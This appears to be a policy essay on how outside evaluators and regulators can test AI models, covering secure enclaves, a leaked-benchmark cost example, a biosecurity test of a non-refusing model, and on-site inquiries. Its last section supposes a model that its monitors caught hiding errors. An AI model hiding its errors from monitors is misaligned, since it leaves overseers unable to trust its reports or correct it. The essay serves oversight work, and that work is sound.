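The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. Companies can fulfil such a pledge without an enclave. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards its commitments under the accord.

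None of this gives developers much legal reason to adopt enclaves for evaluations. Their main reason is that an evaluator may refuse to use its best questions without one.

### Choosing for three cases

**A secret benchmark.** An evaluator has a set of general safety questions that cost $100,000 to write, and each test through an API has an independent 20% chance of leaking them. A reusable enclave arrangement would cost $60,000 in legal work and code review. (All of these figures are invented.)

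For a single test, the expected loss from a leak is $20,000, so the evaluator should use the API and accept the risk. If it plans to test five developers' models with the same questions, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The expected loss is then about $67,000, and the enclave is the better choice. The enclave is even more useful if a leak could go unnoticed, because the evaluator would keep publishing inflated scores. A zero-knowledge proof run by the developer wouldn't help, since the developer would see the questions.

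**A test of dangerous biological knowledge.** A government institute has 200 questions about making a virus more infectious. Its scientists need to read the full replies and want to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Testing through an API would put the questions on the developer's servers, where a leak could help a terrorist as well as spoil the test.

Reviewing the developer's own evidence is useful, but it can't replace testing the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At its current level of access, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This kind of review can find faulty reasoning in the report, but it can't show how the model would perform on the institute's questions.

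The best choice is an enclave on a guarded machine that belongs to neither side, with encrypted replies going only to the institute's graders. If the model can't run on suitable hardware, the institute's staff could take the questions to the developer's building and run the test there on a computer with no network connection. Both sides would watch the test and destroy the disks afterwards. Transferring the weights makes sense only if the institute needs weeks of fine-tuning and can protect the weights at least as well as the developer does.

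**An inquiry into training practices.** A regulator might suspect that a developer kept training a model after its monitors caught the model hiding errors. The evidence would be in training records, source code, engineers' messages and people's memories. Software in an enclave could search the records the developer supplied, but the regulator would first have to find out which records exist.

This calls for outsiders working inside the company, on terms closer to METR's at Anthropic than to Apollo's at OpenAI. They should be able to choose whom they interview and read the messages from the weeks in question. Once they know where the monitoring records are, they could set up an enclave that checks those records every week after the visit ends. Their report should list every document and interview the developer refused, because a finding of no wrongdoing is weak evidence if they couldn't speak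 to the engineers who ran the training.
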